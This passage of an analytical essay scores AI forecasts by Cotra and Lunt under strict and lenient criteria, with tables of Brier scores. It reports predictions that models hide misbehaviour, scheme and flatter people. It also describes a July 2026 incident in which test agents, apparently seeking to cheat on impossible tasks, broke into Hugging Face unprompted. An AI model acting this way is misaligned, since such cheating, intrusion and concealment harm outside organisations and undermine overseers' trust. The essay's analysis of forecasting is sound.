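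| Training against bad behaviour can teach models to hide it | Prediction | Gaming |
| Models will scheme more as they get smarter, especially with reinforcement learning | Prediction | Gaming |
| Models might flatter people instead of informing them | Prediction | Gaming |

Three of the seven are research priorities. Recommending a line of research that later becomes influential shows good judgement, but a recommendation can't be true or false. It could count as a forecast only if Cotra had also said that companies would adopt the technique by a certain date.

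The other four are predictions, and they are closely related. If their average correlation is 0.6, they carry about as much information as 1.4 independent predictions. Wiblin's evidence for them varies in strength. He said that the rise in scheming had "definitely happened" and that research had more or less confirmed that models learn to hide misbehaviour. For awareness and deception, he said only that the subject was now mainstream, which shows that people took the idea seriously but not that it was right.

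The date also matters because Wiblin and his colleagues published the first interview in May 2023, ten months after the essay and more than five months after ChatGPT came out. By then, flattery and similar faults were easier to foresee. Wiblin was careful to say that Cotra had not come up with all of the ideas. But he was introducing a guest rather than assessing her predictions, and he did not mention misses such as her expectation that ordinary safety training would clear up most everyday misbehaviour. His list fairly summarises the lenient column in the table above but leaves out the strict one.

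### A sceptic's predictions for the end of 2027

The sceptic is Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer who thought *AI 2027* was far too aggressive. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, says he had imagined himself at Christmas 2027, drinking eggnog and gloating, and then realised that it wouldn't count unless he published his predictions first. He listed more than twenty, all for the end of 2027. The first two are:

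- "Nothing particularly scary happens", beyond the kind of hype-driven scariness that already existed in 2025.
- "AI is still not meaningfully self-improving."

Lunt wrote that AI would eventually be a major problem, and he predicted that nobody would know how to align it safely by the end of 2027. But he doubted that the danger was close. His main argument was that language models would soon stop improving, because they are good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but very bad at the unconscious search that produces clever jokes and scientific breakthroughs.

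Unlike Cotra, Lunt set a deadline, which makes his claims much easier to resolve. But the words "particularly" and "meaningfully" make them hard to prove wrong, just as "could" does for a warning of disaster. After almost any incident, Lunt could say that it wasn't *particularly* scary. Without those two adverbs, a single scary event or a single AI-designed improvement to an AI system would prove him wrong.

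A commenter raised a similar problem with another prediction on the list, that people will broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing. The commenter expected it to be both true and false, because many people would complain of a plateau while benchmark scores kept rising. Lunt agreed that the wording was somewhat ambiguous but didn't mind, saying that he was not placing bets and that the uncertain wording reflected his own uncertainty. But vague wording also leaves readers unsure what would count as being wrong. A forecaster who is unsure what will happen can word the prediction clearly and give it a lower probability, such as 70% instead of 95%.

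Lunt gave no probabilities for these claims. People usually take an unqualified "will" to mean 90% or more, but he also said that he was just guessing and might be totally wrong. A range of 70–95% allows for both. If a claim comes true, he scores between 0.003 and 0.09, and if it fails, between 0.49 and 0.90.

### Criteria for "particularly scary"

The strict criterion comes from Lunt's sentence. He excluded only the hype-driven scariness that existed in 2025, so something real and worse should count against him. The prediction fails if AI systems, without a person directing the attack, harm an outside organisation more seriously than in any case known when he wrote.

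The lenient criterion comes from his reply in the comments that his forecast and *AI 2027* differed as much as "apocalypse and things basically being the same". On this reading, the prediction fails only if something close to a catastrophe happens. One workable threshold is an incident of the same kind that kills at least ten people, costs at least a billion dollars, or continues for a week after the developer starts trying to stop it. The numbers are arbitrary, but both sides can check whether an incident meets them.

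The break-in at Hugging Face meets the strict criterion because the agents attacked a real company that had no part in the test, and nobody had told them to. The Dwarkesh Podcast presents the incident as possibly "the clearest warning shot we ever get". The attack was real rather than hype, though Lunt could answer that it was less sinister than it sounds. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its problems are unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI had trained the agents to persist even when a task looked impossible, so many of them were looking for a way to cheat because there was no honest solution.

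The prediction therefore failed in July 2026 on the strict reading and is still holding on the lenient one. The strict reading fits the sentence better, because Lunt's reply about an apocalypse was comparing two whole pictures of the world, not defining the word "scary".

The lenient reading also makes the prediction much less informative, because hardly anyone expected a near-catastrophe by the end of 2027. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the post that most of Lunt's predictions matched his own median expectation. He had put the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. Another commenter gave at most an 8% chance to a world as transformed as the one in *AI 2027*. Even if Lunt was 95% sure, he would need about 32 independent claims like this to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 against Lifland's figure,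 and about 429 against the commenter's. If Lunt was only 70% sure, he was less confident than Lifland that *AI 2027* was too fast.

### Criteria for "meaningfully self-improving"

The word "still" implies that the help AI gave researchers in 2025 was not meaningful. A separate item on Lunt's list is that AI will not fully automate AI research. "Meaningfully" should therefore require more help than AI gave in 2025 but less than full automation.

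On a strict criterion, the prediction fails if research done by AI makes AI progress at least 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase. If "most" means just over half, AI's contribution made progress slightly more than 1.5 times as fast, and the prediction narrowly fails. But METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up goes down to 1.3 times. In that case, AI's contribution would make progress only about 1.15 times as fast, and the prediction would not fail.

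Any bar chosen in December 2026 is suspect, because the resolver already knows METR's answer. Lunt's prediction would be failing at a bar of 1.25 times and holding at 2 times, so the safest course is to publish the verdict at several bars. The measurement is also unreliable. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that how much AI speeds up AI research is hard to measure and that the absolute level of the speedup remains very uncertain.

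A lenient criterion requires AI systems to produce a better successor while people make none of the research decisions. That has not happened. As of September 2026, for example, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities.

| Claim | Reading | Status in December 2026 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing particularly scary | Strict | Failed in July 2026 | Already settled, unless the investigators withdraw their findings |
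| Nothing particularly scary | Lenient | Holding | The record of incidents up to 31 December 2027, checked again six months later for cases that companies were slow to report |
| Not meaningfully self-improving | Strict | On the line | An independent assessment of at least two leading companies at the end of 2027 |
| Not meaningfully self-improving | Lenient | Holding | The companies' records of who made the research decisions for their latest models |

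The two claims can also resolve at different times. A single incident can disprove "nothing particularly scary happens" at any moment, but confirming it has to wait until the deadline. "Still not meaningfully self-improving" describes the state of the world on one date, so nothing that happened in 2026 can settle it. If companies refuse to let outsiders assess them at the end of 2027, the right label for that claim is "ambiguous", not "true".

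Other items on Lunt's list are firmer and more informative about his theory. He predicted that AI would still be unable to generate important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem through a deliberate search involving thousands of agents. Some months before the proof, Lunt had commented that he would credit AI only if it made a breakthrough by itself, so he could appeal to the dispute over where the method came from. But even if the method wasn't theirs, the agents would still have produced the proof, and AI is unlikely to lose the ability before the deadline, so the prediction has all but failed. Lifland missed it too, since he disagreed with Lunt about jokes, and perhaps prose, but not about breakthroughs.

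The predicted plateau also looks doubtful, because time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. But Lunt was right that leading models would keep reasoning in text that people can read, at least until July 2026, when investigators could read the OpenAI agents' plans. He was also right that the early progress in *AI 2027* was too fast. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

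### How much of each score comes from events

A reader can separate the effect of events from the effect of the resolver's choices by listing every score that a reasonable resolver could have given before anything happened, then crossing out the ones that events have ruled out. The larger the share of scores that remains, the more the final score depends on the resolver rather than on events.

| Claim | Defensible Brier scores before the events | Defensible Brier scores in December 2026 |
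|---|---|---|
| Cotra: awareness | 0.02–0.72 | 0.02–0.72 |
| Cotra: gaming | 0.02–0.72 | 0.02–0.72 |
| Lunt: nothing particularly scary | 0.003–0.90 | 0.003–0.90 |
| Lunt: not meaningfully self-improving | 0.003–0.90 | 0.003–0.90 |
| Lunt: no important scientific breakthroughs | 0.003–0.90 | 0.49–0.90 |
| An 80% forecast with a clear test, which came true | 0.04 or 0.64 | 0.04 |

In the first four rows, events between 2022 and 2026 did not narrow the range. They met the lenient test but not the strict one each time, so whether the author beat a coin flip depends on which test the resolver chooses. In the fifth row, Lunt did worse than a coin flip, and his confidence affects only how much worse.

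The choice of test matters more than the probability assigned to the hedge. Changing a verdict from true to false raises the Brier score by 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the author's probability. For Cotra's predictions, that is 0.20 at 60% and 0.70 at 85%. Moving from one end of her range to the other, with the verdict fixed, changes the score by 0.14 if the prediction came true and 0.36 if it failed. For Lunt, changing the verdict changes the score by 0.40 to 0.90, while changing the probability changes it by 0.09 if the prediction came true and 0.41 if it failed.

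The stricter 2022 baseline for ordinary safety measures annuls Cotra's gaming prediction, because companies went beyond the measures she assumed. That leaves only her awareness prediction. If it counts as true, the stricter baseline improves her average from about 0.20 to somewhere between 0.02 and 0.16, because it removes her weaker prediction.

Forecasts that give probabilities and concrete tasks leave the resolver much less to decide. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five categories, such as video games and mathematics, the author had named one task with about an 80% chance and a harder one with about 20%. One of the 80% tasks was to match an average ten-year-old at Pokémon, or at another game about as hard, without special training for it. Lunt made a similar prediction for the end of 2027, that AI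 would beat "a wide variety" of video games it hadn't played before, but he gave no probability or standard of play.

The Pokémon forecast still leaves room for argument over which games are similarly difficult and how well a typical ten-year-old plays. But two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the scoring in August 2026, and the author reviewed the results. Delegating the scoring would be much riskier for Lunt's first prediction, because a model would have to decide what counts as "particularly scary", and that decision is worth up to 0.90 points.
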